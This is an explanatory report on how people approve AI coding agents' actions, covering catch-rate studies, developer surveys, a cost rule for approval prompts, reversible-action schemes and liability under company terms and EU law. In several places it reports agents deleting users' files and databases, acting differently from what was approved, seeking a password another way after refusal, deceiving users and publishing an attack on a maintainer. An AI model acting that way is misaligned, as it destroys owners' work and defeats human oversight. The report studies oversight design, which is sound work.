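Two other differences between the experiments could still explain the results. First, people understood their job differently. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and players of the game only had to judge commands. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to write software, so a prompt interrupted their work. Second, the share of requests that were bad differed. As the table shows, bad requests were common in every experiment where people caught a large share of them.

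| Experiment | What people judged | How many requests were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding task | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | Short descriptions | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, asked about everything | Plain sentences | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Raw commands | About a third | About two-thirds |

In everyday use, as in Anthropic's trial, dangerous requests are rare and the prompt arrives while the owner is busy with something else. So 60% is probably too optimistic for the prompts people see today, but 14% may be too pessimistic for someone whose own files are at risk. To find out which cause matters, researchers would need to show the same dangerous requests to people doing their own work, and vary the wording and the number of harmless prompts separately.

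### What people do with real prompts

Usage data can't show whether people catch dangerous requests, because nobody knows how many of the real prompts were dangerous. If dangerous requests are rare, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is consistent with the results of either experiment.

Many dangerous commands would never have reached a prompt, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts turned off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and people caught 60% of those they saw, they would stop at most 45% of all dangerous commands. If they caught them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 10%.

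Allow rules lower these figures further. Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for a language such as Python. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to replace approval prompts with watching the agent and stepping in. That can stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little help against a deletion that takes a few seconds.

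### Developers who check the code but not the commands

Many developers who carefully review the code an agent writes still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

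Checking the code would not reveal a deleted folder of photographs or a leaked password, because neither has to show up in the finished program. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands, but careful reviewing in general made no clear difference.

The survey asked about seven types of action. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to other services. The 61% is the share who often did so for at least one of the seven types, which is much less alarming than doing so for all of them. Approving without close review is also sensible when the agent is working in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

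Developers who knew about the risks were no more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Reading about accidents probably doesn't make people careless; developers who give their agents more freedom may follow the news about them more closely. But the result gives little reason to expect that publicity about wiped drives will make people read approval prompts.

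The developers described their own habits and were not a random sample. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and some that appeared to come from bots.

Another survey suggests that some people notice they are becoming less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

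About three-quarters of these practitioners said they checked requests more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 56% said they would never grant administrator rights. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C: drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. The interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. The same interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting".

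Such habits might have saved Matt Shumer's home folder, because the command named it in full. But they depend on a person noticing that a request is unusual, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. Similarly, only 8.6% of the 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study by Li, Dai and colleagues, noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### How attention fades

People treated computer warnings this way long before there were agents. A 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. Two years later, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, or understood them. But people don't ignore every warning, and a large 2013 study of browser security warnings by Devdatta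 Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's design strongly affected whether it worked. Hossain and colleagues, who draw on this research, expect that when harmful requests are rare, the main danger will be people approving agents' prompts out of habit.

People can become more attentive after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden error that the automatic checks missed, and in others it visibly failed the checks. The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden error came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

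Those last two groups are small, and finding an error in code takes more work than refusing a command. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden error and about six on those where they missed it. They seldom realized they had missed it, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

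## Which actions should need approval, and what the request should show

An approval prompt takes the owner a few seconds, and it prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the owner refuses it. A simple rule is therefore to ask for approval when p × q × L is greater than c. The chance that the action is harmful is p, and the catch rate, q, is the chance that the owner refuses a harmful action. L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the interruption.

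The rule comes from comparing the owner's average costs with and without a prompt. Without one, the owner loses p × L. A prompt costs c and reduces that loss to p × (1 − q) × L, which comes from harmful actions the owner approves by mistake. The prompt therefore saves p × q × L, before subtracting c.

### What one prompt saves

The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that a harmful action destroys 40 hours of work. The catch rates come from the experiments on whether people catch dangerous requests, but the chances of harm are examples.

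| What the agent asks about | Chance of harm (p) | Catch rate (q) | Average saving per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shell command | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | 20 seconds |
| Any shell command, late in a long session | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 7 seconds |
| Any shell command that an automated reviewer has already allowed | 1 in 9,000 | 5% | 1 second |
| A narrow class of risky actions | 1 in 50 | 60% | 29 minutes |
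| The same narrow class, with a less careful person | 1 in 50 | 13.6% | 6.5 minutes |

If each interruption takes ten seconds, asking about every command is barely worthwhile at the highest catch rate and wastes time at the lower ones. Ten seconds is realistic for someone already at the computer, since Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. The owner would spend almost three hours answering 1,000 prompts. Those prompts would save about five and a half hours at a catch rate of 13.6%, but only two hours at 5%.

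Asking for approval of the narrow class of actions is worthwhile at either catch rate. The 60% catch rate may be too high, because harmful requests were common in the experiment it comes from, but even at 13.6% a prompt saves more than six minutes.

A backup changes the result by reducing L. If the owner could restore everything in an hour, a prompt for the narrow class would save 43 seconds at the 60% catch rate, and a prompt for an ordinary command would save half a second at the 13.6% rate.

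The rule doesn't account for delays, such as an agent waiting all night for a sleeping owner to answer, or for harmless actions that owners refuse. Averages can also mislead. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 40 hours' work is an average loss of 2.4 minutes, but someone with the only copy of a thesis may reasonably care more about the rare disaster than the average.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison in *When Should Users Check?* to decide when an agent should stop during a long task. Their model weighs the time a person spends checking against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. They tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's checkpoints cut the time to finish by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The model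 assumes that a person who checks always recognises a mistake, which overstates the value of asking. It also assumes that the agent can redo the work, so it leaves out permanent losses, where asking is most valuable.

### Why needless prompts cost more than ten seconds

A needless prompt also does harm if it makes the person less careful with the next one. In the narrow class, each percentage point of catch rate is worth about 29 seconds per prompt. If ten needless prompts lowered the catch rate for the next important prompt from 60% to 50%, the loss would be equivalent to nearly five minutes, on top of the time spent answering them.

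The size of this effect is unknown, because neither Anthropic's trial nor Yan's experiment isolated it. There is better evidence that people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let every action run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Once prompts are off, they catch no commands, dangerous or harmless. Some of these users may have just been setting up the product as they wanted it, since Claude Code asked about most actions by default at the time.

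"Always allow" buttons have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 products and found only two with any way to narrow permissions that had grown too broad. An allow rule that expired when the task ended would limit the damage from one careless click.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Nobody can say exactly how likely a single command is to cause harm, so most proposals sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how far their effects reach.

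Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define five levels. The lowest is for reading, and the highest includes sending content to outsiders and anything the system doesn't recognise. To count as exactly reversible, an action must meet three conditions:

- Something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The user can restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

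By this test, an edit to a shared document can stop being reversible within minutes. If a colleague adds a paragraph after the agent's edit, restoring the saved copy deletes the colleague's work too. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with files and a small database. Merging the versions preserved both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

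An action's reach matters because a harness can restore only what it controls. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the harness doesn't control that store, even though the same deletion on the owner's disk might be easy to undo.

Shell commands are hard to sort because one command can do almost anything. The harness described in *L3M* (2026) saves the old version of a file before its file tool writes to it, so it treats those edits as reversible. It can't limit or undo the effects of a shell command this way, so it reviews every one by default. This default is cautious, but it makes a narrow approval requirement broad again.

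The number of prompts also depends on the work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would mean about four prompts in 500 actions. A model made those judgements without seeing the customers' wider systems, and about half the actions were software engineering. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to recorded tasks in areas such as banking, travel and customer service. Their rule requires approval for anything the user can't restore exactly, and would have interrupted 1,904 of 8,761 actions in harmless runs, or about 22%. Requiring approval for every action except reading would have interrupted 1,895.

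Sorting by reversibility therefore didn't reduce the number of prompts in those tasks. A stricter rule that required approval only for high-severity actions cut the prompts to 1,087, but it covered only nine of the 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the plain rule covered 18. Those actions were attacks, so the proportions may differ for accidental damage, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

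### Dangers a command shows and dangers it hides

Some actions are easy to recognise beforehand. Formatting a disk, using administrator rights and deleting a backup usually require particular commands, so a harness can always stop for approval before running them. Other actions look routine until someone examines the disk or runs a script. The table sorts several of the incidents by what a harness would have needed to check.

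| Incident | Danger visible in the command? | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's cloud volume | Yes | The word `volumeDelete` |
| Shlegeris's start-up settings | Yes | The use of administrator rights |
| Home folders deleted through `$HOME` | Partly | The folder's location after the shell fills in the variable |
| DataTalks.Club's servers | Partly | The names of the resources that `terraform destroy` would remove |
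| Files behind Windows junctions | No | The real location of each file |
| Gemini CLI's overwritten files | No | A check that the destination folder exists |
| Lemos's live database | No | A trial run, or the address in the test settings |

A harness could find some of the hidden targets without running anything, by following links to their real locations and filling in variables before it shows the request. This would have helped with the junctions, but not reliably with scripts, which can compute their targets while they run.

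Wu and colleagues tested whether reading a script is enough to decide whether to approve it. In their hidden-harm tasks, an AI reviewer saw either a model's prediction of what a command would do, based on its text and the files it referred to, or a report of what the command had done in a trial run. Both methods prevented most of the harm. With the prediction, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the trial-run report, harm was 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions.

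An approval rule that covers only recognisable commands will therefore miss some of the worst accidents. A rule that covers only deletions would miss even more, because overwriting accounted for 44% of the harm in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Saving earlier versions of files is a better way to handle overwriting than asking for approval of every edit.

### Where developers draw the line

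Developers' own limits largely match the recognisable part of the narrow class. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues:

- 56.1% would never grant administrator access.
- 69.2% were less willing to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other permissions, and 23.4% would never allow it.
- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
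- 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access.

One interviewee said they would be "extremely careful" about driver installations and changes to system settings, and would probably make such changes themselves.

These answers show what developers want an agent to ask about, but not whether they would catch a dangerous request. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. 31.8% said they check which file the request names, while 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. The sample came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Home users may also want to approve different actions, especially if they don't know what administrator access allows.

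The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action. They also want the scope of a refusal to be clearer. If an owner refuses to let the agent read a password file, the agent may look for another way to get the password. A single "deny" button doesn't show whether the owner meant only "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

### Approving a plan, a command or the result

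A plan is the easiest thing for an owner to judge, because it concerns what they want done. Anthropic found that people in coding sessions make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. But the agent may do something else after the owner approves the plan. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different from what they expected.

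Approving each command gives the owner tighter control over what runs, but the owner has to work out what each command will do, and the same command can do different things in different projects.

If the harness first runs the command on a copy, the owner can approve the result instead of the command. In one task set by Wu and colleagues, the user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, which would also have deleted three tables. The trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the AI reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database. The reports on these trial runs were typically under one kilobyte. When they left out the changed text, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

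The agent shouldn't be the only judge of the result. When Wu and colleagues showed an agent its own changes through YoloFS and left it to undo the bad ones, with no final review by a person, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. No one has tested whether people judge such reports as well as the separate AI reviewer did. A trial run can't safely send a real email or payment, so the owner has to approve those before the agent sends them.

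Another drawback of approving only at the end is that one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Seven of eight people in a small preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues disliked it for this reason. For a long task, a sensible approach would be to approve the plan at the start and review the results in batches, with a separate prompt for anything that can't wait or can't be undone.

### Tying the approval to the exact effect

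None of the kinds of safeguard that Wang and colleagues reviewed combined strong protection with a light burden on the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals and also found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

A clear prompt can still mislead if the agent writes it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that the request should come from the action itself, and that the approval should cover only that action. They compare this with European rules for online payments, which require the code that approves a payment to be tied to the amount and the recipient. If either changes, the code no longer works.

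Their system records the exact action, writes the approval request from that record, and runs only the recorded action. In one test, the user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. Fifteen AI models acting as approvers all allowed the email when they saw only the agent's description, and all refused it when they saw the full list of recipients. Across 23 harmful requests, the models' catch rate rose from 30% to 98%.

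The fuller requests also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless actions, up from none. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used phrases such as "report placeholder" instead of real text, and the models objected to sending a placeholder. Without these refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

These approvers were AI models and computer simulations, so the results don't show how often people would catch the same requests. Kodathala and colleagues also tested deliberate deception, while most of the accidents on home computers involved honest mistakes. The design should still help with such mistakes, because the request would show a folder's real location even if the agent had mistaken it for something else.

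It is unclear whether the request should include the agent's explanation. Removing it made almost no difference to the AI models, but a simulated approver that always believed the explanation benefited from the fuller request only after the researchers removed the explanation. Until someone tests this with people, it is safer to put the facts first and label the explanation as the agent's own.

Approving the text of a shell command isn't enough, because the same text can have a different effect by the time it runs. The approval should cover the list of files or resources the command will affect, and the harness should request approval again if that list changes before the command runs. Terraform can already do something similar. It can save a list of everything it is about to remove, and it won't carry out the removals if its records have changed since.

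A useful request to a home user might read: "Delete 1,204 files from Documents/Clients. Last night's backup contains 1,180 of them. The other 24 can't be restored." The user could open the list of 24 files, allow the deletion once, refuse it, or tell the agent not to delete client files at all. This example draws on the finding by Hossain and colleagues that people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included the user's original limit and the combined effect.

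### A policy for a home user

For example, someone who uses an agent to sort photographs, tidy documents and answer email on one laptop would first set up a backup that the agent can't reach, then share one folder with the agent instead of the whole disk.

| Action | What should happen | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Read or edit files in the shared folder | Runs without a prompt, and the computer keeps earlier versions | Evidence that overwriting is common; judgement that prompts for edits aren't worth the time |
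| Delete files in the shared folder | The files go to a holding area, and the owner reviews one list at the end | Judgement; nobody has tested how carefully owners read such lists |
| Change or delete files elsewhere | Blocked unless the owner shares another folder | Evidence that 42% of reported harm reached beyond the project folder |
| Use administrator rights, or change disks or start-up settings | Asks every time, with no "always allow" button | Judgement, supported by what developers say they would refuse |
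| Delete backups or switch them off | Blocked | Judgement, because losing the backup makes every other mistake more costly |
| Send a message or make a payment | Asks, showing the recipient and the full text or amount | Evidence from AI and simulated approvers, not from people |

An owner can already set up part of this, for example by giving Cowork, Claude's desktop agent, access to a folder without permission to delete. The product's developer would have to build the holding area and the check against a backup.

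Approving on a phone is convenient for someone who is away from the computer, but it may not be safer. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approving on a second device gave no measurable protection beyond approving through a trustworthy prompt on the same computer. The tests didn't cover an attacker who had taken over the computer.

### A policy for a five-person firm

A small firm, unlike a person living alone, can have someone other than the person who gave the task approve the riskiest actions. This takes longer, perhaps five minutes of a colleague's time. But suppose losing the live database would set five people back two working days each, or 80 hours in total. If an action has a 1-in-50 chance of causing that loss, and the colleague would catch 60% of such mistakes, asking for approval would save nearly an hour on average. These figures are illustrative too, and no study has measured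 whether a second person catches more.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents' actions in 12 classes, from reading and writing drafts for a person to moving money and creating more agents. A firm that runs an online shop can start from these classes but needs fewer of them.

| Action | What should happen | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Draft emails, invoices or code for a person to use | Runs without a prompt | Judgement, because a person still has to send or use the draft |
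| Work on a test copy of the shop | Runs in a sandbox, with passwords that open only the test copy | Evidence from four database losses in which the agent could reach live data |
| Change the live shop or its database | A second person approves the changes after a trial run on the copy | Evidence for trial runs with AI reviewers; judgement about the second person |
| Delete live data or backups | The agent has no password for this, and a person does it by hand | Evidence from PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, which lost access to their backups along with the data |
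| Make payments or file tax returns | The agent prepares them and a person submits them | Judgement, because the firm may be unable to reverse them |
| Change permissions or give another agent access | The owner approves each change | Judgement, because one approval can allow many later actions |

The firm should also decide who may add allow rules, and have that person delete old ones every month. The monthly interval is a guess, but without a regular check the rules will tend to accumulate, because staff add them to get past a prompt and have little reason to remove them.

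## Who bears the loss

An owner who approves a harmful command loses the files and also weakens any claim for compensation, because the company behind the agent can argue that it showed the command and waited for approval. If an automated reviewer had allowed the same command, the owner could argue that the company's own product had failed. An approval prompt can protect the owner, but when people approve most dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, it may help the company defend itself against a claim more than it protects the owner's files.

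At present the click often makes little difference, because the companies' standard terms leave most of the loss with the user either way.

### The companies' terms

Cursor's terms put the risk on the user with or without approval prompts. Under the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, Cursor's developer, anyone who turns on automatic execution assumes all the risks, including data loss, and must arrange suitable safeguards and monitoring. Another clause makes users bear all the risks of using any of the agent's suggestions, so someone who keeps the prompts on and approves a deletion is hardly better off. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traces that broader clause to a June 2025 update.

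OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including by setting limits and reviewing actions. This clause covers a feature called dots "and related agentic features". A separate clause on Codex deals only with software licences, so it's unclear whether the duty to supervise applies to Codex. In any case, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, exclude damages for lost data.

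Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) hold users responsible for all the agent's actions, warn that those actions may not "operate as you intended", and tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, these terms cover Claude Code and Cowork on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The terms took effect ten months before auto mode became the default. In auto mode, users see many actions only after the agent has taken them, when it is too late to check a deletion.

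Google makes users of Antigravity "solely responsible" for what an agent does and for authorising its access to data. For small firms, the November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* makes them responsible for supervising the agents as well. In its general US terms, Google (2026) excludes liability for indirect losses but doesn't limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

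All four companies cap what they could owe. The table applies their US terms to a free user and to someone who has paid $20 a month for a year.

| Company | Cap | Free user | $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
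| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

The maximum of $120 comes to $3 an hour for someone who lost 40 hours of work. An OpenAI user might get nothing, because the terms exclude damages for lost data. These limits apply only as far as local law allows.

The terms give little advice about backups. OpenAI's two documents don't mention them, and Cursor's terms recommend keeping copies, but only in case a change to the service cuts off the user's access.

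A small firm may also have to pay when other people bring claims against an AI company. OpenAI requires business users to cover its costs if a third party sues over their use of the service, and Anthropic's consumer terms require this of every user. If an agent deleted a rental firm's bookings and a stranded customer sued the AI company, the firm could owe that company's legal costs on top of its own losses. Firms on business plans have different contracts, and Hua and colleagues report that the 2025 versions from OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at 12 months' fees, with some exceptions.

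Consumers in Europe have stronger rights. In the Danish version of its terms, Google (2026) acknowledges a legal guarantee for consumers and sets no cap on what it owes them, but it limits what it owes business users to €500 or 125% of a year's fees, whichever is greater. In a 2026 version of its UK consumer terms, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses, normally up to six months' fees or £100, and doesn't limit paying subscribers' right to a service of satisfactory quality. But those terms forbid business use, so a self-employed bookkeeper who let Claude work on client accounts under them would be breaking the contract, which could weaken a claim.

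### Claims in the United States

OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and they can also go to small claims court. Neither arbitration nor small claims court is likely to produce a published ruling that other owners could rely on.

Some owners have to depend on the company's goodwill. Hua and colleagues point out that the refund Replit promised Jason Lemkin depended on goodwill.

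*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the July deletions as an incident that harmed users economically. An AI system wrote the classification, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The entry gives no guidance on who should compensate the users.

### Europe's new product liability rules

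The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It counts software as a product. According to IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, this includes online services and AI systems, but not free and open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw might therefore fall outside the rules.

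The directive also lets people claim for destroyed or corrupted data. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, a claim can cover, for example, files deleted from a hard drive, including the cost of recovering them. Someone who can restore the files from a backup at no cost generally has no loss to claim.

But the rule covers only data "not used for professional purposes", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises it. The European Commission's broader 2022 proposal excluded only data used *exclusively* for professional purposes, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The final directive excludes data with any professional use because, according to a recital, lawmakers wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

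The test applies to the data rather than the computer, so if an agent wiped a sole trader's only laptop, the owner could claim for holiday photographs but not for client accounts. An address book that listed both relatives and customers would probably not qualify either. The rule for property is more generous and excludes only things used exclusively for work, so a laptop with mixed use still qualifies. A company can't claim at all, because the directive compensates only natural persons. PocketOS's bookings would not have qualified, and neither would a syllabus like the one William Baude lost.

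Where the directive applies, a company can't use its terms to exclude or cap its liability. The owner still has to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts will consider how the company presented the product and how people could be expected to use it. A warning about full-access mode would be part of that presentation, but under the recitals, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. The Codex home-folder deletions look like a fairly strong case, since OpenAI said it didn't want the system to behave that way even with full access.

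A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the owner's fault contributed to the damage. The company could argue that approving `rm -rf` on a home folder was such a fault. The owner could reply that people often approve prompts without reading them, and that a company should design for the way people use its product.

Courts have not yet tested either argument under the new rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, consumers there may have to rely on older rules in the meantime, because private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until national law adopts it. The starting date is also harder to apply to agents, because companies update them constantly and a court may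 have to decide whether an update created a new product.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts photographs or edits a shop's website normally falls outside these categories, but a small firm that used an agent to rank job applicants could come under the rules.

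Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

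The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Insurance against broken promises

Hua and colleagues designed their insurance scheme because they think the usual ways of getting compensation are slow and the result often doesn't match the loss. To get compensation, the user may also need records held by the company that would have to pay.

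In one scheme, the agent's provider makes a specific promise, sets a payout for breaking it and deposits money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. If the promise is not to destroy anything without consent, the provider lists the tools that count as destructive. The agent breaks the promise if it uses one of these tools without prior permission covering the action.

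The harness records each action and permission. After each entry, it sends the user a signed code calculated from the whole record so far, so a record altered later would no longer match the code. To make a claim, the user puts down a deposit, which they lose if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the user's code, the user wins the claim.

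Hua and colleagues considered how the scheme would have handled nine real incidents. In one, an agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The scheme didn't fit this incident at all because it can't be used to judge whether an article is defamatory. For Replit's deletion, the scheme could have established a violation if Replit had listed the database tool as destructive and the harness had recorded the missing permission.

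The scheme works less well for shell commands, so it is weakest for many of the accidents that happen on home computers. In Matt Shumer's case, it could have checked whether anyone had approved the exact `rm -rf` command, but not which files the command would delete. In Summer Yue's case, it could have identified each unapproved email deletion if the harness had recorded her consent and the agent had used a dedicated tool for deleting mail. Her screenshot suggests the agent used shell commands instead, in which case the scheme could have flagged only an unapproved command, not the emails it deleted.

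If the user approved the exact command, the promise was not broken and the user gets nothing, even if they misunderstood the prompt. Someone in full-access mode might also get nothing if that setting counts as permission under the promise.

The scheme cost less than one cent per session to run in the researchers' tests. But the provider sets the payout in advance, so it may be far below the value of the lost files. Hua and colleagues haven't worked out how large payouts and deposits should be. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the deposit before real users do.

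### The company or the person who approved

Companies could accept more responsibility without a new law or a blockchain. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' consumer terms, points out that a business that sells an agent can promise its customers limited protections even if the maker of the underlying model does not.

The argument for making companies pay is that they choose the defaults. To illustrate, suppose that each year a safer default costs $1 per user and prevents a $20,000 loss for one user in 10,000. It saves users an average of $2 each, so it's worth having. But if the company never owes more than $240 for a loss, the default saves the company only 2.4 cents per user in compensation. Companies also care about their reputation. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs after Jer Crane's post drew wide attention, but an owner whose complaint goes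 unnoticed has less influence.

The argument for leaving responsibility with the user is that the user gives the order and decides what the agent can reach. The company can't tell whether a folder contains the only copy of a thesis, and it can't make the owner keep a backup. If companies paid for every loss, some owners might take fewer precautions, and careful subscribers would pay higher prices to help cover the losses. Companies might also refuse risky tasks that owners want done.

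The legal effect of an approval would influence which safeguards companies build. If any approval freed the company from liability, companies could cheaply protect themselves by adding prompts, even if people stopped reading them. If approval made no difference, companies would have more reason to build sandboxes and undo features, but they would also have to pay when an owner knowingly approved a deletion and later regretted it.

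As a compromise, an approval could shift responsibility to the owner only if the prompt showed what the action would destroy and whether the owner could recover it. Someone who reads that 24 client files can't be restored and still clicks "delete" has made an informed choice, but someone who approves `make clean` may not know that it deletes the source code. Under this rule, the company would have to record what the prompt showed, and it would bear the loss when it couldn't determine an action's effect beforehand.
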